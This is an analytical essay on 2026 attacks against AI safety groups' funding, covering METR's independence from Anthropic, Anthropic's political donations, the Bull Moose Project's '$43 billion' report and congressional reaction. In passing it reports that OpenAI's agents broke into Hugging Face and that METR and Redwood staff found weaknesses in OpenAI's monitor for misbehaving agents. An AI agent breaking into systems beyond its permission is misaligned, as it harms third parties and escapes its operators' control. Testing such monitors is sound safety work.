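METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. Protos doubled this to an "annualized" $142 million, although one good half-year is weak evidence about the next. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* names four of METR's funders: the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. It says organisations linked to effective altruism also contribute. It doesn't say how much each donor gave, and without those amounts nobody outside METR can calculate its largest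 donor's share.

METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for its part of a joint project with RAND on tests for dangerous abilities. The Audacious Project gathers money from many philanthropists for a few large proposals each year. With that gift and the four named foundations, METR seems to have a wider donor base than Resolution or Redwood, so Bass's word "overwhelming" is doubtful in METR's case.

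METR also refuses money from AI companies whose models it tests and from those companies' employees. That rule will matter more once Anthropic's staff can give away their shares. Karnofsky has noted on LessWrong that these employees could become "a major source of donations" for groups that might review AI companies from outside. METR would have to turn down the gifts they may be most eager to make. It could still receive the same shares indirectly through a pooled fund's grant, unless it asked such funds where their money came from.

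METR accepts free model access and computing credits from the companies. It could not do its work without that access, which a company could withdraw if it disliked a report. Bass's theory requires a much longer chain of incentives, in which METR softens its findings to raise Anthropic's share price, which enriches Good Ventures, which might then give METR a larger grant. If a harsh report cut Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, then even at the highest estimate of its stake, Good Ventures would lose about $120 million, or roughly half a per cent of its assets. METR's share of that loss would be tiny, whereas losing access to Anthropic's models would hurt it at once.

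### Moskovitz's and Berger's replies

Moskovitz answered that the shares were in the foundation and that he would not benefit personally. Berger wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. Both replies clarified something Bass's readers could easily have misunderstood, but neither addressed his main complaint, which was about the grants the shares could pay for. Bass had already said that the shares belonged to Good Ventures. Berger's distinction makes little practical difference because Coefficient recommends almost all of Good Ventures' grants.

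A commenter replied to Berger that Daniela Amodei was married to Coefficient's co-founder, and that there would be a conflict if any of Coefficient's directors were large donors to METR. Amodei's marriage to the co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is public record. The commenter gave no evidence that any director had donated to METR, and METR's rule should prevent a gift from Karnofsky while he works at Anthropic.

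A better answer to Bass would have been to publish how much of METR's budget came from Good Ventures, directly or through others, and how much of Good Ventures' portfolio was in Anthropic. In October, Coefficient and Good Ventures announced a default rule against keeping such stakes, but it covers new investments and does not apply to the existing Anthropic shares.

### Is METR independent in practice?

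Two days after Bass's post, Gyges (2026) made a stronger case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and it barely depends on Moskovitz. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from those companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Gyges added that METR had too few staff for the job and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

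METR's history supports the point about social ties. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center under Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had once shared a house with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, and became a separate organisation in 2023. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. People with the skills to examine these systems have mostly learned them at the companies or among their friends, so a stricter standard would leave very few candidates, but the conflict of interest remains.

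METR's published work offers more direct evidence of whether it protects Anthropic's interests. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's staff had access to non-public material and found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. An evaluator whose main aim was to protect the value of Anthropic's shares would be unlikely to have published that finding.

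A second review, in October, was gentler. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned Anthropic's method but agreed that the risk was low. An honest reviewer could reach that conclusion, but critics could see it as a sign of capture because Anthropic had agreed a month earlier to let METR work inside the company for eight weeks. METR has also been hard on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. It reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for catching misbehaving AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

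The two reviews show that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but they are a small sample, and neither found that Anthropic should withhold a model from sale. Doing so will be harder if METR finds something that could cost Anthropic billions of dollars while METR's evaluators are working in the building with the company's permission.

### Public First Action

Anthropic directly funds political advocacy through Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that two former members of Congress launched in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. The group supports three super PACs: Public First, which backs candidates of either party; Jobs and Democracy, a Democratic committee; and Defending Our Values, a Republican one.

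Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The company said the group could use the money only for public education and policy work, not to influence an election, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). Meanwhile, the group's committees supported candidates including Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, and Brian Poindexter, a Democratic House candidate from Ohio, according to NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying*.

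Transformer worked out from that condition that undisclosed donors had supplied the $5.5 million or more that Public First Action had passed to the super PACs by spring 2026. Anthropic was the group's only publicly known donor, and the company's first $20 million could not go to elections. The group would not discuss its other donors, citing its general policy. The condition is less strict in practice than it sounds, because if Anthropic pays for the group's policy staff and advertising about AI, the group can use other donors' money for campaigns.

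Six individuals had given openly to the super PACs, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that passing donations through the nonprofit "seems pretty standard" and that he had wanted to counter the AI industry's political spending. Allies of both parties do use such groups. Transformer objected that Public First Action's main demand of AI companies is transparency. One reader agreed and argued that the group had also alienated possible allies on the left by spending in contested primaries.

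Anthropic's leaders and staff have since given more in their own names. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported Dario Amodei's gift in July. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* says that several employees contributed another $2.15 million in the same quarter. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an automated comparison of 13 reports, found that other outlets gave totals of $1.26 million and $2.2 million. The difference is close to Amodei's $1 million, so some reporters may have counted his gift with those of his staff.

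The charge of financial interest is stronger here than it was against Moskovitz's think tanks, because a company is funding a group that campaigns for rules on its own industry. The Wall Street Journal noted that Anthropic's critics accuse it of using regulation to hinder competitors, while the company says its concern about safety is sincere. Amodei has called for mandatory outside testing and for government power to stop the release of dangerous systems, which would bind Anthropic too. But a large company can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small one, so such rules could give Anthropic a commercial advantage even if its concern is sincere.

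Anthropic's preferences also differ from those of other safety groups, which makes Bass's description of a single network harder to defend. That autumn, Nathan Calvin of Encode publicly criticised Anthropic over a leaked bill it had drafted, which would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules. Amodei answered him at length, citing Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 and for export controls. Encode had fought for SB 53, and a federal law like the one Anthropic drafted could have overridden state rules of that kind.

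## 2026: Whether the attack weakened as funders multiplied

AI safety groups had more donors at the end of 2026 than in 2023, and some of them disagreed with each other in public. If this had weakened the single-network charge, critics would have attacked the groups' funding less often and named Moskovitz less when they did. Critics would also have begun to distinguish between groups with different donors, and lawmakers would have given the charge less weight.

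The attacks grew louder as funders multiplied, and critics kept treating groups with very different donors as one. They did come to target others besides Moskovitz, mostly Anthropic's leaders and effective altruism as a whole. Congress seems to have largely ignored the attacks, probably for reasons that had little to do with the groups' funding.

### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

The Bull Moose Project is a populist-conservative advocacy group that wants federal law to override state AI rules. According to its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026*, it published a report on AI safety's donors in late April. In the executive summary of *The $43 Billion Machine*, the group claims that a small network of effective altruist "megadonors" and people at Anthropic had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion.

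| Part of the total | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges by Anthropic's founders | $37.8 billion | 86% |
| Coefficient Giving's grants, for all causes | $3.9 billion | 9% |
| Everything else already spent | $2.0 billion | 5% |

In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, the group's president, Aiden Buzzetti, attributed the pledged money to Anthropic's founders. The amount matches Transformer's estimate of their pledges to the last decimal place. This is unlikely to be chance, because the same inputs give $38.3 billion unless one rounds at each step, as Transformer did. Bull Moose therefore probably took the largest number in its attack from Transformer, a newsletter funded mainly by Moskovitz's grantmaker.

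The founders could still revoke these pledges, which were worth $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's November share offering. The same method would now give a figure of $118 billion for the machine, even if nobody had given another dollar.

The $5.9 billion is real spending, but much of it had nothing to do with AI. Weiss-Blatt's count of AI safety money, which is on the high side, reached $1.6 billion by the end of 2024, and Manifund lists another $566 million for 2025. These total about $2.2 billion, or 5 per cent of the $43.7 billion. By the same two counts, roughly $1.2 billion of Coefficient's $3.9 billion went to AI and related risks. The rest paid for malaria prevention, farm animal welfare, scientific research and other causes. In his press release, Buzzetti described all the money spent so far, including the malaria funding, as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes".

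The political figures are also shaky, because descriptions of them are hard to reconcile. The executive summary says the network's political giving exceeds $611 million, 99.8 per cent of it to Democrats. In the press release, 99.8 per cent is the Democrats' share of donations from Anthropic's founders, board and employees, a much smaller group. A New York Post column quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* describes the $611 million as going to AI safety organisations as well as candidates. Bull Moose's figure for Moskovitz himself is better supported. It says he has given $135 million, all to Democrats, which is consistent with earlier reports that the couple gave roughly $123 million in three presidential elections.

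Bull Moose lists the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) among the network's "front groups, captive think tanks, and fiscal sponsors". Moskovitz's grantmaker had given the Center for AI Safety an exit grant in 2023 and had last funded FLI in 2020. FLI relies on money from Buterin, whom the executive summary doesn't mention. Separate funding did not protect even FLI from the charge.

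According to the technology blog Pixel Envy, Bull Moose itself shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million. The blog also criticizes the Post for quoting the head of Build American AI without explaining who funds that group. The blog goes too far in treating Bull Moose as a voice for OpenAI's side, because in the same quarter Bull Moose applauded an antitrust bill aimed at the largest technology platforms. But Buzzetti thanked Bull Moose's supporters in his quarterly update without naming them, so readers cannot examine his group's donors the way he examines those of other groups.

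### Eighty journalists and a magazine cover

On 14 May the New York Post, a conservative tabloid, reported that effective altruists had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in leading newsrooms. The blog Awesome Capital copied the article (*Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists embedded*, 2026). The Post apparently got its number by adding the totals from three programmes: the Tarbell Center's fellowships, the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network and the Omidyar Network's Reporters in Residence.

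According to the Post, George Soros largely funds the Pulitzer Center's programme, and Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy runs the third. Neither man is one of the effective altruist donors behind AI safety. The Post connected their programmes to the movement because the Centre for Effective Altruism "endorses" both, and because the Omidyar Network had bought Anthropic shares. A reporter who took an Omidyar fellowship to avoid Moskovitz's money would still be among the 80.

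The Post said the reporters frequently endorse Anthropic but cited no article in which one did. It also put the company's value at $183 billion, less than half the valuation investors had given it in February, which is a reason to doubt its other figures.

Bentham's Bulldog, in *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*, replied that people who think AI matters had paid for reporting on it and had never hidden the fact. This is a good answer to the suggestion of a secret plot, but it does little to show whether the money affected the coverage, since a donor can influence a newsroom openly. In Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, which covered an earlier round of this dispute, Tarbell argued that attempts to discredit its journalists proved why its funding was so important, but by that reasoning even fair criticism would count as proof.

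The argument returned in September, when TIME ran a cover story on AI systems that improve themselves. According to *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026), published by the conservative site Townhall, two of the story's three authors were affiliated with Tarbell and TIME didn't disclose it. If that is right, TIME should have told its readers. Townhall also reproduced a social media post that called Tarbell an organisation "controlled by Kamala Harris megadonor Dustin Moskovitz".

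The evidence supports the weaker claim that Coefficient could badly damage Tarbell by withdrawing its funding. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account, says that Tarbell's funding comes "in significant part" from Moskovitz's grantmaker, Coefficient, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of it as of 2025. Neither article cites an instruction from Moskovitz or a story he changed.

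### The administration's new villain

Most of the September attacks followed two events. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about four months at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and warned in a widely read thread that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Four days later Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower development, and the Trump administration responded by attacking a philosophy.

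Scribner (2026) collected the administration's statements in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The Defense Department posted its slogan about Americanism. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the thinking behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Sacks reused his phrase from the year before, "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump called the idea of AI taking over a hoax. None of the officials Scribner quotes mentions Moskovitz. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, likewise described officials portraying effective altruists collectively as the enemy.

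The following week a memo on the movement circulated inside the White House. AFP later called it "a White House memo", but Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained it, reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work there. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network. The adviser called their family and professional ties, including those to Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, "the Anthropic knot". Bankman-Fried also appears in the memo, but Curi and Caputo do not mention Moskovitz in their account of it.

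The memo also accuses the movement of putting "shrimp over families" and machine minds over Americans, and it brings in abortion and veganism without connecting either to Amodei. An attack on a movement can draw on anything any member has ever argued, not just on the causes a donor funds, such as the criminal-justice grants Fox News used. An AI think tank then has to answer for essays on shrimp even if neither it nor its funder had any part in them.

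Some of the hostility had little to do with philanthropy. By April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the company had sued the administration. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that White House staff had advised against a meeting between Trump and Amodei because he was "a little too weird". Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, as Yáñez-Richards reported for the Spanish news agency EFE. He objected that a small enlightened group wants to restrict everyone else, and he would presumably object just as much if that group had many small donors.

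### The Stanford Review's chain of links

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the longest attempt that autumn to prove coordination. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government slowdown of AI. According to the paper, the plan began with the disclosure in July that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, continued with an open letter by AI company staff, an outside investigation and Coxon's resignation, and ended with Amodei's essay.

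Many of the links the Review draws are social. It treats an account on the Effective Altruism Forum as evidence of membership, though anyone can open one. It also reports who shared a house, who married whom, and that the head of Redwood Research once dated an FTX executive. METR has disclosed strong social ties between its staff and the AI companies, so the general picture is fair. But friendships alone don't show that the people involved are following a joint plan.

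Several of the financial links fail when checked against dates or amounts. Page Hedley runs Guidelight AI Standards, which helped organise the staff letter. The Review connects him to Bankman-Fried through Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. But Hedley was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025, after FTX had collapsed in 2022.

Hedley's colleague Steven Adler donated to Jobs and Democracy, a Democratic super PAC whose funding the Review traces to Anthropic through Public First Action. Anthropic said its gifts could not go towards elections, and in any case Adler was giving money to the committee, not taking money from it.

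The Review also says that Jaan Tallinn founded and leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and FLI, two of Encode's supporters. That is roughly true of the fund, but Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre lead FLI, where Tallinn is one of five directors. Still, because he has a role in both, Encode's donors are less varied than the two names suggest.

The Review's account of Congress is no stronger. The Review notes that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced AI bills two days after the July disclosure, and that Anthropic ranks near the top of both men's lists of contributors. Companies cannot legally give to congressional candidates from their own funds, so such lists usually combine donations from a company's employees and its political committee. The Review itself describes Obernolte's bill as an amended version of an existing one. He had also worked on AI oversight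 since at least 2023, when he signed the House Science Committee's letter to NIST.

The Review's case is stronger on Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people, including Nathan Calvin of Encode, reposted the thread within 15 minutes. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), relying on reporting by Pirate Wires, adds that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence was trying to book him for an interview on 9 September. The firm represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known author on extinction from AI, and works with the institute he founded. Coxon answered "Not at all" when Fox News asked him the same day whether he had worked with any third parties.

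Coxon's answer to Fox is hard to defend. He told the Washington Post that he had worked with no organisation before posting, and that about ten people in a group chat had helped spread the thread. Even if the firm joined only afterwards, his answer left out people who were helping him. The episode is evidence for the fourth premise of the charge, that people in this field act together, at least for one launch.

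It is much weaker evidence about funders. RedState does not report who paid the firm or that it had any contact with a donor. Townhall found that Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship from a Good Ventures programme in 2022, at least two employers earlier. Nobody has shown that the larger sequence of events was planned. It began when OpenAI's own agents broke into another company, a break-in that OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed themselves. Advocates who had wanted stricter rules for years used the opportunity, as advocates do after an oil spill or a train crash.

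### From one billionaire to a movement?

The target has changed since 2023, as a comparison of the main texts shows. "Claimed" means the critic asserts or strongly implies control over what people do or say.

| Text | At the centre | Funders named | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, October 2023 | Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz | One main funder | Claimed; salaries documented |
| Sacks and Weiss-Blatt, in Fortune (2025) | A circle of billionaires | Four | Claimed; grants documented |
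| Washington Examiner on Tarbell, November 2025 | Effective altruist donors | Four | Implied; grants documented |
| Bull Moose Project, April 2026 | Moskovitz, with Anthropic's founders | Four, plus Anthropic insiders | Claimed |
| New York Post, May 2026 | The movement | Seven | Claimed; funding documented |
| Townhall, September 2026 | Moskovitz | One | Claimed; one scholarship documented |
| Memo in the White House, September 2026 | The movement and Amodei | Bankman-Fried, in Curi and Caputo's account | Claimed |
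| The Stanford Review, autumn 2026 | The movement | At least six | Claimed; help with one launch documented |

The charge shifted from one billionaire toward a movement, though not neatly, as two Washington Examiner articles illustrate. In November 2025, the newspaper's article on Tarbell was about "tech donors", with Moskovitz prominent. Ten months later, Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, described groups that warn about AI as backed by Anthropic's allies.

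But critics have added targets more than they have replaced them. Bull Moose still put Moskovitz "at the center" in April, and Townhall named only him in September. The Dossier has published an article on his money as well as *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, which presents Amodei and Sam Altman as would-be leaders of an AI cartel. The effective altruism movement was not a new target either, since Politico had already tied Open Philanthropy to it in 2023.

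New donors explain little of this. Moskovitz and Tuna were still supplying about half of the field's money in 2026, and most of Anthropic's staff could not yet give their shares away. Critics turned to Amodei when he quarrelled with the administration and called for a slowdown. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, focused on Bankman-Fried almost four years after his money ran out, when he was in prison, so Strom was not choosing targets by their share of the field's funding.

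Critics target prospective donors too. In July Pirate Wires republished an attack on the movement's philosophy. Two weeks later, its *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) discussed the fortunes that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might soon give away, though most of them had not yet given anything.

The wider target also makes it harder for groups to answer the charge by finding other funders. On Manifund's figures for 2026, the concentration index for the field is about 0.33 when each listed funder counts separately. If a critic counts everyone except the OpenAI Foundation as one movement, that block has about 86 per cent of the money and the index rises to 0.77, well above the 0.54 of the year before. Any new donor who worries about AI joins the block, because it is defined by that worry.

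The critic is partly right, because agreement among think tanks is weak evidence when donors who share an outlook have picked them all. A think tank is still much safer with ten donors than with one, because the ten are unlikely to leave together. But the critic would be wrong to infer that the donors give orders together. None of the texts in the table includes a funder's instruction to a grantee about what to say.

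Critics also did little to distinguish between groups. The Stanford Review treats METR, which names several large foundations among its funders, much as it treats Redwood Research, which relied mainly on one Coefficient grant. In 2025 the Washington Examiner described FLI as "itself funded by Open Philanthropy", five years after the last of those grants. Groups that had found other donors got no visible credit for it from their opponents, though officials may have given them some privately.

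### How the movement replied

Someone accused of being one billionaire's employee can publish a list of donors, but someone accused of belonging to a movement has to prove that they don't. Several people tried. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, and her brother has also said he is not a member. The September memo named them both anyway.

Effective altruism's organisers responded in November in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Insults by then included "The AI Doomsday Cartel", from the conservative Daily Caller. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said the ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand in good faith, and he saw the attention as a chance to explain them. Sjir Hoeijmakers of the charity platform Giving What We Can said it was good that the movement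 had no leader, though it meant "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian nonprofit and attended the movement's New York conference, rejected the idea that its members all think alike.

The movement's lack of a leader is a fair answer to the claim that someone directs it, but it also means that nobody can speak for it or correct a false statement with any authority. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of effective altruists placed themselves on the left, so the movement can look one-sided to a Republican even if its members disagree about a great deal.

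Robinson added that global health had for many years received much more money than AI. That undercuts Bull Moose's arithmetic, but it is becoming less true as AI, the cause that draws the attacks, takes up more of Coefficient's giving. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* quotes Richard Chappell, a philosopher who supports the movement, calling global catastrophic risk, which includes AI, "the most controversial" of its three main causes.

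### Polls, hearings and bills

The attacks failed to calm the public, if that was their purpose. Forlini noted that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and cited a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relayed another national poll in which nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI development. David Shor's polling showed large majorities in both parties for immediate government action, even after the pollster mentioned the risk from China. Mowshowitz would like all this to be true, but doubted that the full extent of the shift would hold up.

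Members of Congress didn't avoid the accused groups either. Twenty-seven reposted Coxon's thread, according to The Stanford Review, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon when inviting colleagues to a private briefing. Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky founded, said he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. That autumn, he went to a meeting planned with one representative and counted at least six who came in with questions.

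A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on rogue AI agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified not long after Bass had told nearly 5 million viewers that METR was on Anthropic's payroll. An observer whose account Mowshowitz reprints found the senators well informed and "extremely bipartisan". Josh Hawley, a Republican, brought a slide about the Hugging Face attack. The observer was sympathetic to the witnesses, and a few senators may not reflect the views of Congress as a whole. But senators who thought the funding charge disqualified METR could have asked for a different witness.

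Three other things that happened at the same time are each a better explanation for the charge losing its force than the increase in donors.

The first was the Hugging Face attack in July. Before the attack, a legislator who was unsure about AI risk had to decide whether to trust the people warning about it, and their funding was relevant. Afterwards the legislator could point to an event that OpenAI had admitted, so it mattered less who funded the witnesses. Public concern then rose quickly after Coxon's resignation, which gave members of both parties a reason to hold hearings whatever they thought of Moskovitz.

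The midterm elections in November were the third. Democrats won both chambers, and they take over the committees and their subpoena powers on 3 January 2027. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) have been collecting lawmakers' plans for inquiries in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. The entries from 24 November to 1 December are about Google's treatment of schools, Nvidia and its chief executive, and companies that supply the Department of Homeland Security, and none is about AI safety's donors. The election results are weak evidence about the charge, because AI ranked only 22nd among voters' concerns a few weeks earlier and few voters can have based their choice on think tanks' finances.

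There is also no good baseline. In 2023 and 2024 the charge led to some pointed letters, such as Ted Cruz's to federal agencies, but nobody measured then, or has measured since, how many offices turned a group away because of its funder. An aide who reads about Moskovitz's donations and declines a meeting leaves no public record, and outsiders know least about the Republican offices where this is most likely. A useful test would compare how often those offices met with groups that depend on Coefficient and groups that don't, before and after July 2026. Most of the data would come from the groups' own calendars.

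The attack may have had some effect in the White House, though it apparently had none elsewhere. Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown, and the memo could have hardened his advisers' views. But he had turned down the idea the week before the memo circulated, and his officials gave other reasons, chiefly the race with China. The memo seems more likely to have helped justify a decision he had already made.

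Democratic control will probably change which accusation matters. Calling someone a Kamala Harris megadonor will not do much damage in front of a Democratic committee chair. A tie to an AI company might, because the new majority's announced inquiries are mostly about large technology firms. *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, in the left-leaning Talking Points Memo, opens with the AI industry. Safety groups that replace Moskovitz's money with gifts of Anthropic shares would be better protected against last year's accusation of partisan funding than against an accusation of industry ties.
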